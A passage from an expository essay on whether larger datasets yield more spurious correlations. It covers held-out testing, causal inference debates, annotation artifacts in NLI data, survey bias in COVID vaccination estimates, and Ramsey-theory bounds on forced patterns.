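The economist Gary Smith objects that testing on held-out data doesn't rule out chance patterns if the analyst keeps searching. If a pattern fails on the held-out half, the analyst can try another, and with enough candidates something will pass on both halves by luck. Suppose there are 10,000 columns of random numbers and a test that one unrelated column in 20 passes. About 500 columns will pass on the first half of the data and about 25 on both halves, though half of those 25 will correlate in opposite directions in the two halves, which a careful analyst would notice. Gollnick (2018) argues more generally, in *Induction is not robust to search*, that selecting evidence by repeated search is cherry-picking, even if the searcher is trying to select for validity.

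The objection is correct about repeatedly reused test data, but there are two remedies based on the same arithmetic. The first is to test the 25 surviving columns on new rows. One of them would probably pass a one-in-20 test by chance, so each should have to pass a one-in-500 test. That threshold is much less strict than the one needed to correct for all 10,000 columns.

The other remedy is to count the rules tried. If an analyst checks k rules against the same m test rows, the bound applies with |H| = k. Trying 10,000 rules on 10,000 test rows widens the margin only from 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points. This count is valid if the analyst lists the rules in advance, or learns only that each one failed and stops at the first success. An analyst who uses exact scores to design the next rule could have tried many other rules if the scores had been different, and |H| must include those too.

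Both remedies depend on conditions that often don't hold. Researchers may not record how many patterns they tried, and an economist with one history of share prices has to wait years for another.

### Variety instead of repetition

In *Aspects of theory-ladenness in data-intensive science*, the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch argued in 2015 that large datasets help because they contain variety. He drew on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every relevant respect except one. If someone in an unfamiliar room flips one switch, leaves the others alone and sees the ceiling light change, they learn that the switch affects the light. If two switches always move together, a thousand observations won't show which one controls the light.

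Pietsch thinks that some common algorithms work in a similar way. A classification tree, for example, splits the data by the feature most informative about the outcome, then repeats this within each part. He argues that the tree will find the true cause if a single feature is sufficient for the outcome, the features include everything potentially relevant and describe it in suitable categories, background conditions stay the same, and the examples cover all relevant combinations. He says there is then "enough data to avoid spurious correlations". He grants that extra features make coincidences more likely, but says that more examples of different combinations make them less likely.

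A simple calculation supports him. Suppose the outcome and 1,000 irrelevant features are all yes-or-no and vary like independent coin tosses. Each new example eliminates about half of the features that have matched the outcome so far. On average, about one survives ten examples, and the probability that any survives 30 is about one in a million. But this assumes, as he does, that the true cause completely determines the outcome. If there is noise, the true cause will sometimes fail to match, so one mismatch can't eliminate a feature, and the analyst needs many more examples.

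Pietsch claims in *Big Data* (2021) that the most successful algorithms for large datasets use this kind of reasoning, and he extends the claim to large language models in *Nothing New Under the Sun*. As evidence, he points out that developers look for text from many different contexts and usually delete repeated sentences, which would be odd if repetition were what mattered. He accepts that a model can't separate two words that always occur together. He also says that one can tell whether the training data were varied enough only afterwards, from the quality of the predictions, so in practice his argument doesn't replace testing on new data.

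### Whether complete data reveal causes

Galli (2023), in *Causal Inference from Big Data?*, objects that even ideal data don't identify causes. For the sake of argument, Galli grants Pietsch data that include every combination of features the causes could produce, with no measurement errors or chance correlations. Several causal structures can still fit the same data. If two features and an outcome are always present or absent together, one feature may cause both the outcome and the other feature, or the features may form a causal chain. Without further assumptions, the data don't even show which is the cause and which is the effect.

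This matters when people want to change an outcome as well as predict it. Suppose an algorithm finds that three signalling pathways are overactive in tumours that respond poorly to chemotherapy. Doctors could use all three to predict how patients will respond. But the data don't show which pathways drive tumour growth and which are by-products of it, so choosing a drug target requires experiments.

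In his 2026 reply, *Big Data and Causation*, Pietsch accepts that rival causal models can fit the same data, but says that they agree about which features make a difference under the conditions observed. He imagines an observer from another planet who sees that the street is wet exactly when Anna wears her raincoat. Rain causes both, but as long as Anna is always outdoors, the data can't rule out that the raincoat wets the street. Data from days when she stays indoors do rule it out, because the street is sometimes wet when she isn't wearing the raincoat.

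Pietsch accepts the odd consequence that, under the original conditions, changing whether Anna wears the coat counts as a way of changing the street, because there the coat never changes unless the rain does. His position is consistent, but it gives up most of what Galli was asking for. A doctor who blocks a pathway with a new drug creates conditions that the records don't contain, and the rival models predict different results under those conditions.

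Galli's cases pose little problem for prediction when conditions stay the same, since the raincoat predicts the state of the street well. They also don't concern chance correlations. Galli sets those aside and says that an analyst can recognise and correct them only with another, possibly larger, dataset. Pietsch agrees that such correlations grow stronger with the number of variables and are useless for prediction.

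Like Cabrera, he concludes that relying on a correlation requires a justification that involves causes. Held-out testing, an apparent counterexample, offers a guarantee only if the data source stays the same, and people often need causal knowledge to judge whether it will.

Canali and Ratti, in *Between quantity and quality*, regard Pietsch's work as the most systematic defence of the idea that more data is generally better, but they doubt the idea. Extra data reduces random error without necessarily reducing systematic error, which comes from how a study selects and measures its cases. They discuss the "Big Data paradox", the claim that larger studies are less likely to produce a range of estimates that contains the truth. They find this formulation misleading. It is wrong for unbiased samples but can be right for biased ones. If a survey's selection method shifts a true 50% to 52%, a sample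 of 100 gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the range will usually include the true figure. A sample of a million gives a margin of about 0.1 points around 52%, so the range will exclude it.

Their other doubts are practical. Large datasets are more likely to contain gaps and mistakes, and a team that collects more records has less time to check each one. Wearable health monitors, for example, use so many different sensors that researchers struggle to assess the quality of the readings. If the mistakes are random, more data can make up for some loss of quality. If such errors halve a real correlation, an analyst needs about four times as many rows to distinguish it from chance, so a team with ten times as many rows can still detect it more reliably than it could with the smaller, cleaner dataset.

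## The view that biased collection is the real source

The third view is that most harmful correlations come from habits shared by the people who produce the data, and that a larger dataset only establishes them more firmly. The best-documented case is a language task for which paid workers wrote the examples.

### Sentences that reveal their own labels

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, called the hypothesis, follows from another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) in 2015, researchers showed online workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. The three labels are therefore about equally common, and someone who sees only the hypothesis should have to guess.

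Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave a simple text classifier only the hypotheses. It labelled 67% of them correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. They attribute this to the methods workers used to write quickly. Workers could easily contradict a caption by negating it or saying that the people in it were sleeping. "Cat" is a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. For neutral sentences, workers added a detail such as "tall" or "sad", or gave a purpose for the action, which made these sentences longer. For entailments, they often deleted words from the caption or replaced "dog" with "animal".

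The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. They paired a caption about two dogs running through a field with the entailment "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became strong signs of entailment in the finished corpus. Their example of a neutral sentence gave the puppies a purpose for running, "to catch a stick".

Checking the examples one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each label can be correct even though the distribution is skewed. Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal it either, since the same workers wrote those sentences with the same habits. Gururangan and colleagues retrained three full inference programs. The best one was right on 93.4% of the test pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had solved, but on only 72.7% of the others. That gap suggests that the program used the same clues, although the second group may also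 be harder for other reasons.

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation correlates with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text that people write under more natural conditions. The correlation is therefore an artifact of collection, like the X-ray marker.

Replacing the workers with language models did not reduce the bias. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave the SNLI workers' instructions to GPT-4 and two other models. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored between 86% and 96% on the models' sentences, compared with 72% on a matching part of SNLI. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 44,500 contradictions. Many of the revealing words came from the prompt. A classifier trained on the human sentences did better on GPT-4's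 sentences (88%) than on new human ones, so GPT-4 seems to have reproduced some of the workers' habits more consistently than the workers did.

### A model of biased writers

Gardner and colleagues' broad definition of "spurious" assumes that understanding language is a "competency problem", in which no single word gives any information about the label. Every word should therefore appear equally often with each label. Understanding a sentence means combining its words, so a program that can predict the label from one word has learned something other than the language.

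They then model how people depart from this ideal. Suppose a writer imagines film reviews drawn from a pool in which "amazing" is equally common in favourable and hostile ones. Whenever the writer imagines a hostile review containing the word, they discard it with probability r and imagine another. Out of 200 imagined reviews containing "amazing", all 100 favourable ones survive, along with 100(1 − r) of the hostile ones. The favourable share among the survivors is

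100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r).

The share is 56% if r is 0.2 and 67% if r is 0.5. Gardner and colleagues suggest only that the results resemble what biased writers produce, not that people write this way. The formula does not include the number of reviews, so a large collection has the same expected share as a small one.

### How a small bias becomes detectable

What does change with size is how clearly the bias stands out from chance. Let n now be the number of times a word occurs, and let p₀ be the rate at which it would go with a given label if there were no bias, which is 1/3 in SNLI. The observed rate p̂ (p-hat) varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n). The test statistic z measures how many of these standard deviations separate the observed rate from p₀:

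z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

If the word's true rate is p₀ + ε, then p̂ − p₀ is ε on average, and the expected value of z is

ε√n / √(p₀(1 − p₀)).

Without bias, z averages zero and typically differs from zero by about 1, however often the word occurs. Any fixed bias, however small, makes the average grow in proportion to √n. This is because the chance correlations described in the previous section shrink as 1/√n while the bias stays the same, which makes the bias easier to detect.

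Suppose an analyst reports a word when z exceeds 4.5. Setting the expected z equal to 4.5 and solving for n gives 4.5² × p₀(1 − p₀)/ε², which for three labels is 4.5/ε². A word with a bias of 10 percentage points therefore has roughly an even chance of being reported after about 450 occurrences, and a word with a bias of one point after about 45,000. Gardner and colleagues describe a slightly stricter test, with a 1% chance of any false alarm among 28,000 words. Under the Bonferroni correction, this test requires a z of about 4.96, which raises the two counts to about 550 and 55,000.

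The counts that Proebsting and Poliak report for their part of SNLI show how far some words exceed these thresholds:

| Word in the hypothesis | Most common label | Share with that label | Occurrences | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | entailment | 95% | 128 | 15 |
| tall | neutral | 85% | 418 | 22 |
| Nobody | contradiction | 93% | 592 | 31 |
| sleeping | contradiction | 84% | 1,747 | 45 |

"Humans" has the most lopsided share but the lowest z, because it is rare. Earlier studies ranked words mainly by their share, so they tended to overlook common words with a mild bias. Gardner and colleagues found very many such words in the full corpus. "For" and "to" have the highest z for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment. These fit the workers' habits, since "to" and "for" often introduce a purpose, and the instructions' example of an entailment began with "There are".

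When they repeated the test on a random 24% of SNLI, far fewer words passed. This follows from the formula, because √0.24 is about 0.49, so a word with a z of 8 in the full corpus would have a z of about 3.9 in the sample. The sample is as biased as the corpus, but it contains too few occurrences for the test to distinguish the smaller biases from chance.

Gardner and colleagues say that realistic datasets deviate more from the competency assumption as they grow. The number of detectable deviations does increase, but their sizes stay the same. A learner can still use a one-point bias in a large dataset that noise would hide in a small one, and Gardner and colleagues found some evidence that networks respond to words with mild biases.

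The argument also assumes that the additional data come from the same procedure. If they come from more writers with different habits, the biases partly cancel out. Gardner and colleagues expect this to help with personal quirks but not with habits that all the writers share, such as those from the instructions or from society.

### Whether "amazing" is a spurious signal

The obvious objection to the competency assumption is that "amazing" does signal praise. If 80% of the reviews containing it are favourable, the word will pass the 4.5 threshold after about 56 occurrences, even though nothing is wrong with the data. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful to a program that only sorts reviews, but call it a red herring when the aim is a machine that understands how people express opinions.

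Even for that aim, the assumption is sometimes false. Their second dataset concerns whether a phrase belongs to the verb, as "with forks" does in "We ate spaghetti with forks", or to the noun, as "with meatballs" would. They treat each pair of verb and preposition as one feature and find that many pairs predict the answer, but they concede that some of these links are not artifacts. With "have" and "of", for example, the phrase belongs to the noun except in archaic or unusual constructions, so a program that learned this link would have learned some grammar.

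Eisenstein shows that words can predict labels even if no writer is biased in any ordinary sense. Suppose that favourable and hostile restaurant reviewers both use "was" in 90% of their sentences and "wasn't" in the other 10%. The favourable reviewers write "was delicious" or, occasionally, "wasn't disappointing", and the hostile ones write "was disappointing" or "wasn't delicious". If the two kinds of review are equally common, 90% of the sentences containing "delicious" are favourable. Both groups would have to negate exactly half of their sentences for neither the verb nor the adjective to carry any information about the label. A richer grammar adds more such conditions, so words that carry no information about the label are extremely rare. The unbiased pool in Gardner and colleagues' model is therefore unlike anything people write.

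Eisenstein's alternative is the causal definition, under which a word's correlation with a label is spurious if changing the word wouldn't change the label. Changing "pizza" in "the pizza was amazing" usually wouldn't, so its correlation with praise is spurious. Word counts can't identify such correlations, so someone has to know the subject. Eisenstein acknowledges that the definition misses negation, since adding or removing "not" often changes the label. The correlation of "not" with the label therefore counts as legitimate, like that of "delicious", even though negation was one of the artifacts that started this research.

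*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of spurious feature. Some, like the name of a film's director, are irrelevant to the label, and a model should ignore them. Others, like negation, can be necessary but not sufficient to determine a sentence's label, so a model has to use them together with the rest of the sentence. The paper argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks.

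Schwartz and Stanovsky extend the competency assumption until it becomes implausible. If "good" is spurious because "not" can precede it, then "very good" is spurious too, because people write "not very good". Any longer phrase can appear in a sarcastic passage, so eventually nothing remains for a model to learn from. They also think many of these correlations are useful defaults. A reader who learns that someone received a gift assumes the person was pleased, unless the text suggests otherwise.

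If "spurious" means that a correlation will not hold where people use the model, the correlation between "amazing" and positive reviews is not spurious for a program that classifies ordinary reviews. The correlation between "sleeping" and contradiction is spurious almost everywhere outside SNLI. Gardner and colleagues' test flags both words, so the number of flagged words overstates the number of harmful ones.

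The √n argument still holds despite this objection, because it doesn't need the competency assumption. Suppose p₀ is instead the word's rate in the texts on which people will use the model. Then ε is the part of the correlation that won't hold in those texts, and more data from the same source still make that part look better established. But an analyst seldom knows this p₀ and can't get it from the training data.

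### Meng's formula for a biased sample

Survey statisticians face the same problem when some kinds of people are more likely to answer than others. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the resulting error. If n people answer out of a population of N, then

respondents' average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Across the whole population, σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the quantity, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between that quantity and whether a person answers. Let G be a person's value, let R be 1 if they answer and 0 if they don't, and let f = n/N be the fraction who answer. The formula follows in three steps.

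1. The respondents' average is the population average of R × G, divided by f.
2. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f.
3. The covariance equals ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, because √(f(1 − f)) is the standard deviation of R. Dividing by f gives the formula.

Random sampling typically keeps ρ around 1/√N, which is about 0.00007 for the 232 million eligible American voters of 2016. Nothing keeps it that small when people decide for themselves whether to answer. From a large survey about the 2016 presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump. If 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, had answered with this bias, the error in an evenly split vote would have been 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points, which is typical of a random sample of only 400 people. The usual formula for the margin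 of error, which ignores bias, would have given less than a tenth of a point.

This is the Big Data paradox that Canali and Ratti discuss. In Meng's words, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

A larger survey reduces the error if ρ stays the same, because the middle factor, √((N − n)/n), falls as n grows. But ρ often grows with n. Suppose half the population is vaccinated and vaccinated people are twice as likely to answer. Then two thirds of respondents will be vaccinated, whether a thousand people answer or a million. The biased-writer model gives the same result with r = 0.5. In Meng's formula, the rise in ρ cancels the fall in the middle factor.

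Nobody can calculate ρ from the survey's own responses, because everyone in the sample answered. That requires an outside figure for the population.

### Three surveys of vaccination

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) of US adults who had received a first COVID-19 dose.

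| Survey | Responses, January to May 2021 | Typical size | Overestimate by mid-May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 4,525,633 | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 606,615 | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 11,421 | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

The official counts are imperfect, but a 5% error in them would change each overestimate by only about three points. In April, a week of the Facebook survey estimated the national vaccination rate less accurately than a random sample of ten people would. By May, bias had also reduced the effective size of the Census Bureau's survey by more than 99%. The 95% confidence intervals of the small Axios–Ipsos poll contained the official figure in ten of 11 waves.

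Part of the error came from who answered. People with no more than a high-school education made up 39% of American adults but only 21% of the Facebook sample, even after its operators adjusted for age, gender and state. These people were less likely to be vaccinated. This imbalance can't explain all of the error, since the Census Bureau adjusted for education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points. Axios–Ipsos used a panel recruited by post, and Ipsos provided tablets and internet access to members who had none at home.

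Small surveys can be just as biased. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the official figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys differed significantly from the benchmark vaccination rate for people aged 18 to 59, and 24 of the 29 were too high. In India, the international version of the Facebook survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, was wrong by 37 points on average, while a survey about a tenth of that size was wrong by 14, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. These comparisons show that a larger sample doesn't remove bias, but they don't show that size causes it.

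Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), two of the Facebook survey's operators, replied in *Big data, big problems* to an early draft that put the survey's effective sample size at 20. They concede that the survey overestimated vaccination, but say that they designed it to detect changes and compare places. A bias that is the same everywhere cancels out in a comparison. They calculate that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did on 27 March, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. They add that people may misreport whether they are vaccinated, in which case ρ no longer measures only who answers.

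Their defence is stronger for comparisons between states than for the national trend. Agreement between the survey's ranking of states and the official one rose from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the survey's national error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey substantially exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

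## How much regularity is forced at real sizes

Van der Waerden's and Ramsey's theorems guarantee patterns in every dataset above some size. Their practical importance depends on that size and on how the guaranteed patterns compare with those in random data, because an analyst who knows what to expect from chance won't be impressed by anything weaker. Mathematicians know enough to assess both for a dataset with a million entries.

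### A million digits

Every string of 0s and 1s with at least W(k;2) digits contains k equal digits at equal spacing. Kumthekar, Gasarch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Values and Bounds for Four Color Quadratic Polynomial van der Waerden Numbers*, list the only seven exact van der Waerden numbers that anyone has found. Four of them are for strings of two different digits:

| k | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
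|---|---|---|---|---|
| W(k;2) | 9 | 35 | 178 | 1,132 |

A string of a million digits is longer than 1,132, so it must contain six equal digits at equal spacing. Nobody has proved that it must contain seven. For larger k, the guarantee comes from an upper bound by Timothy Gowers:

W(k;2) ≤ 2^(2^(2^(2^(2^(k+9))))).

For k = 3, this upper bound is 2^(2^(2^(2^4096))), although the true value is 9. The number 2^4096 alone has 1,234 digits. Kumthekar and colleagues mention another upper bound that was far too high, for a related problem about strings made from four different digits. One proof showed that any such string of about 84 quadrillion digits must contain two equal digits whose positions differ by a perfect square. A computer search later found that 58 digits are enough.

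Mathematicians show that a given length does not force a pattern by constructing a string of that length without it. *New Lower Bounds for van der Waerden Numbers Using Distributed Computing* (Monroe, 2016) describes a method based on prime numbers. For the prime 11, position n holds a 1 if n leaves the same remainder as some square number when divided by 11, and a 0 otherwise, so positions 1 to 10 are 1011100010. Three copies of this block, with one extra digit before, between and after them, make a string of 34 digits. This string has no four equal digits at equal spacing as long as the four extra digits are not all the same, and its length is one less than W(4;2).

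Twelve copies of the block for the prime 136,859 give a string of 1,642,309 digits without 13 equal digits at equal spacing. The longest pattern guaranteed in every string of a million digits therefore has between six and 12 terms. Monroe suspects that constructions like this one are nearly the best possible, because they match five of the seven known values. If so, the longest guaranteed pattern probably has close to 12 terms.

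*A new lower bound for two-color van der Waerden numbers* (Campos, Fox and Schildkraut, 2026) tightens the limit on what long strings force by proving that W(k;2) is at least about k·2^(k−1) for large k. Elwyn Berlekamp had proved this bound in 1968 for cases where k − 1 is prime. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro found the general construction, which combines Berlekamp's strings for several primes.

### What coin tosses supply

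Random strings contain much longer patterns than these. We can estimate the longest by counting the progressions, or sets of k equally spaced positions, in a string of N digits.

1. A progression with spacing d extends over (k − 1)d places, so it can start at N − (k − 1)d different positions.
2. Adding this up for every spacing that fits gives about N²/(2(k − 1)) progressions.
3. The probability that k coin tosses all agree is 2^(1−k).
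4. The expected number of uniform progressions is therefore about 2^(1−k) · N²/(2(k − 1)).

For a million digits, this formula gives about three billion uniform progressions of six terms and 22 million of 12 terms. The expected number falls to 1.8 for 34 terms, 0.86 for 35 and 0.42 for 36, so the longest uniform progression in a random string of a million digits has about 35 terms, usually between 33 and 36.

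| Digits in the string | Longest pattern that every string contains | Typical longest pattern in coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 4 | 7 |
| 1,132 | 6 | 16 |
| 1 million | between 6 and 12 | 35 |
| 1 billion | between 6 and 20 | 54 |

The gap persists at larger sizes. Setting the expected number equal to 1 gives k ≈ 2 log₂N − log₂(k − 1) for random strings, while the bound from Campos and colleagues implies that the forced length is at most about log₂N. In very long strings, chance patterns are therefore at least about twice as long as forced ones. If the string uses three different digits, for example to record whether a share price rose, fell or stayed the same, forced patterns become ever shorter relative to chance ones as the string grows. This is because the length needed to force k equal digits grows faster than any exponential function of k, as Fox and Hunter (2026) prove in *Three-color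 van der Waerden numbers grow super-exponentially*.

A forced pattern appears in every string, including every string a coin can produce, so random data contains at least as much regularity as the theorems force. An analyst who compares a pattern with random data has therefore already allowed for forced patterns.

### Groups among a million customers

Ramsey's theorem for pairs gives a similar result. Suppose an analyst marks every pair among a million customers as similar or dissimilar. The Ramsey number R(k,k) is the smallest number of customers that guarantees a group of k whose pairs are all similar or all dissimilar.

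Paul Erdős and George Szekeres showed that R(k,k) is at most the number of ways to choose k − 1 things from 2k − 2, a classical bound that Lu and Wang (2026) quote in *Retained-Set Descent for Diagonal Ramsey Numbers*. The bound is 705,432 for k = 12 and 2,704,156 for k = 13, so a million customers must include a uniform group of 12. Better bounds for small groups, like those Radziszowski collects in his survey *Small Ramsey Numbers*, might raise the guaranteed size slightly above 12.

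*Some recent results in Ramsey theory* (Morris, 2026) outlines the recent proofs that first made the bound exponentially smaller for large k. Lu and Wang have since lowered it to 3.69507^k. Their bound doesn't help with a million customers. They prove it only for sufficiently large k, and even if it held for k = 12, it would give about 6.5 million, worse than the classical figure. It improves on the classical bound only from about k = 50, where both exceed 10^28 customers.

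If the analyst tossed a coin for each pair instead of comparing the customers, the expected number of uniform groups of size k would be the number of possible groups times 2^(1 − k(k−1)/2). For a million customers, this is about 260 when k is 33 and 0.0009 when k is 34. The largest uniform group would therefore almost always have 33 members, compared with the guaranteed 12.

The same calculation shows that no theorem could guarantee a uniform group of 34 in every dataset of this size. If coin tosses produce fewer than one such group on average, at least one way of marking the pairs produces none. Erdős used this argument to show that Ramsey numbers grow exponentially.

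### The cost of naming a pattern

A progression of 35 equal digits doesn't help to compress the string. A million digits contain about 15 billion progressions of that length, so it takes about 34 bits to specify the start and the spacing, one more to specify the repeated digit, and about five to specify the number of terms. The description therefore takes about 40 bits and replaces only 35. The pattern doesn't help with prediction either, since the next digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

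The two numbers are close because the longest chance pattern has a length k at which the number of candidate progressions, multiplied by 2^(1−k), is about 1. Taking logarithms shows that the bits needed to pick out one candidate, plus one for the digit, come to about k. Searching more places turns up longer patterns, but specifying their locations then takes more bits. The same is true of the customers, where naming the 33 members of a uniform group takes about 535 bits and saves 527.

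Forced patterns are even less useful. Describing a progression of 12 equal digits also takes about 40 bits but saves only 12. By contrast, if every seventh digit in the record were a 1, a description of similar length would save about 143,000 bits.

### Goodman's minimum and the US Congress

By Goodman's theorem, at least about a quarter of all trios in a large group must be uniform. Pawliuk and Waddell compare this minimum with real data.

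1. Suppose one of N people is similar to a of the others and dissimilar to b of them, where a + b = N − 1. There are ab ways to choose one person of each kind, which is at most ((N − 1)/2)².
2. In a trio that isn't uniform, exactly two of the three people are similar to one of their companions and dissimilar to the other. Adding up the choices in step 1 for all N people therefore counts every such trio twice.
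3. There are thus at most N(N − 1)²/8 trios that aren't uniform, out of N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 in total. For large N this is three quarters, which leaves at least one quarter.

In the Congress data, the lowest share of uniform trios at any cutoff was 27.1%, compared with a minimum of 24.8%. Tosses of a biased coin could produce this excess, so it is not evidence of structure. If a fraction t of pairs is similar and the pairs are independent, the expected share of uniform trios is t³ + (1 − t)³. A split of about 58.4% to 41.6% gives 27.1%, and a split of 95% to 5% gives the 85.8% found with a cutoff of three votes.

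A low figure also doesn't show that the data lack structure. Suppose Congress had two parties of m members each, and members always voted with their own party and against the other. The only uniform trios would be those within a single party. There would be m(m − 1)(m − 2)/3 of them, exactly Goodman's minimum for 2m people. Under the rule in the 2019 version of Pawliuk and Waddell's paper, only an excess over the minimum is meaningful, so this perfectly polarised Congress would have no meaningful regularity.

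Their separate figures for each party are more informative. As the cutoff rises from 0 to 17 votes, the share of similar pairs climbs from almost none to all of them. If the pairs were independent, the share of uniform trios would fall to about 25% when half the pairs were similar. Among Republicans, it never fell below 46.1%. Independent pairs could produce this result only if the share of similar pairs jumped from about a quarter to about three quarters between one cutoff and the next. Such a jump is unlikely, because the share of uniform trios changes only slightly between nearby cutoffs. The Republican votes therefore probably had some real structure, perhaps because some members voted with the party much more often than others. This conclusion comes from the comparison with random pairs, and Goodman's minimum adds no further evidence for it.

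### Real data are not typical strings

Real files don't resemble typical strings, so Calude and Longo's step from "most strings are random" to "most correlations are spurious" doesn't hold for them. English text usually shrinks to less than half its size when zipped, and photographs compress well because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. The chance that a random string of 1,000 digits can be compressed to half its length is less than 2^(−500).

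Even for random-looking data, counting strings doesn't show how many of the candidate correlations are real, and the proportion of spurious findings depends on that number. Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 possible correlations, of which 100 are real, with a test that detects 80% of real correlations and wrongly passes 5% of the others. The analyst will find 80 real correlations and 45 spurious ones. If only ten were real, the analyst would find eight real correlations and about 50 spurious ones.

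Real data are simpler than random data, but that simplicity does not protect analysts from chance correlations. In *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hamzi, Clausel and colleagues (2026) find that these correlations are more common between simple series than complex ones. For example, the distance between Neptune and the Sun correlates with burglary rates over some periods because both follow a simple trend.

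Hamzi and colleagues first used the logistic map, which computes each value from the previous one as x′ = rx(1 − x). With r = 3.4, the series settles into a short repeating cycle, and compression software reduces it to about 2% of its size. With r = 3.9, the series is chaotic and compresses only to 89%. For each setting, they generated 200 pairs of series from different starting values, and neither series in a pair influenced the other. The correlation was stronger than 0.3, in either direction, for every periodic pair and for none of the chaotic pairs. The contrast is extreme because both series in a pair follow the same equation, so two periodic series repeat the same cycle and can differ only in their timing.

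The second experiment, which is closer to ordinary data, used pairs of independent random series, each 500 steps long, that varied in smoothness. Fewer than 5% of rough pairs had a correlation stronger than 0.10, but about 25% to 40% of the smoothest pairs did. In a smooth series each value is close to the one before, so 500 steps contain much less information than 500 independent rows. By the 1/√n rule for chance correlations, the smoothest series behaved roughly like 70 to 130 independent rows.

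Hamzi and colleagues added up the steps to make series that wander, as share prices do, and found that chance correlations were common whether the steps were rough or smooth. They therefore advise analysts to remove the wandering first, for example by looking at changes instead of levels, and then to distrust strong correlations between series that compress well.

These experiments are more convincing than the theorem that accompanies them. The theorem bounds the probability of a correlation above a fixed level between two independent strings of n digits by a constant times 2^(−n(a+b)), where a and b are the strings' complexities per digit. For coin tosses, a and b are close to 1, so the bound shrinks like 2^(−2n). But 2^(−2n) is the probability of a single pair of strings, and the number of pairs with such a correlation grows exponentially with n, so the theorem can't be right as stated.

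Calude and Longo may still be right that spurious correlations are common in some kinds of data, such as economic records full of trends. But they would be common because those records are simple, whereas Calude and Longo's argument relies on most strings being random.

### The simplicity bubble

Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues (2021), in *A Simplicity Bubble Problem in Formal-Theoretic Learning Systems*, try to extend Calude and Longo's conclusion to data that favour simple patterns. They say a dataset deceives a learning algorithm if the algorithm finds a model that passes all its tests on the available data, including held-out rows, but fails on fresh data. They call this a simplicity bubble because the model is too simple for the process that generates the data.

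Their theorem uses a Busy Beaver function, BB(n), which is one more than the largest number that any program of at most n bits can print. BB eventually outgrows every function that a program can compute. If it didn't outgrow one of them, a short program could use that function to print a number larger than BB permits.

1. No program of n bits or fewer can print a number as large as BB(n), so every number of at least that size has an algorithmic complexity above n.
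2. A program that prints a dataset needs only a small addition to print the number of entries instead. A dataset with at least BB(n) entries must therefore also have a complexity above n, apart from a small constant.
3. Abrahão and colleagues assume that randomly chosen programs generate the data, which gives a dataset of complexity K a probability of about 2^(−K). Each dataset of this size therefore has a probability of at most about 2^(−n).
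4. They construct a deceiving dataset of this size whose complexity exceeds n only by an amount that depends on the learning algorithm. Its probability is thus 2^(−n) multiplied by a factor that depends only on the algorithm.

Apart from that factor, the deceiving dataset is at least as probable as any other particular dataset above the threshold. This doesn't mean that most large datasets deceive. A run of 100 heads is as probable as any other particular sequence of 100 tosses, but very few sequences look like it. The factor can also be extremely small. If the extra complexity in step 4 is 10,000 bits, the factor is 2^(−10,000).

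The threshold is too high for any practical application. In the proof, the dataset must have at least BB(n) entries, where n is at least the complexity of the learning algorithm. A program of a few lines can print a tower of a million 2s, each the exponent of the one below, and real learning software is longer than that. The threshold is therefore higher than this tower, which is far larger than Gowers's bound for k = 3 or the number of atoms in the observable universe.

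The theorem also doesn't conflict with the guarantees for held-out testing, which assume that old and new examples are independent draws from one source. Here, the new examples can follow a rule that there was no sign of in the old ones. This can be a problem for any prediction about the future, whatever the size of the dataset.

Abrahão, Cavassane and colleagues later argued, in *A simplicity bubble problem and zemblanity in digitally intermediated societies* (2023), that this limit may cause unpredictable problems in societies that rely on machine learning. They borrow the word "zemblanity", the opposite of serendipity, for unwelcome findings that people should have expected. But their argument needs the same enormous datasets, so the theorem is no evidence that today's larger datasets mislead learning algorithms more easily than today's smaller ones.

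## Whether candidate patterns multiply faster than examples

Adding rows to a dataset weakens chance correlations, while adding columns strengthens them, and rows and columns often grow together. A hospital that treats more patients may also record more about each of them, and a longer text contains words and phrases that a shorter one doesn't. The effect of size therefore depends on how fast candidate patterns multiply compared with rows, and on what a learner does with the patterns it finds.

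### Smith's simulations

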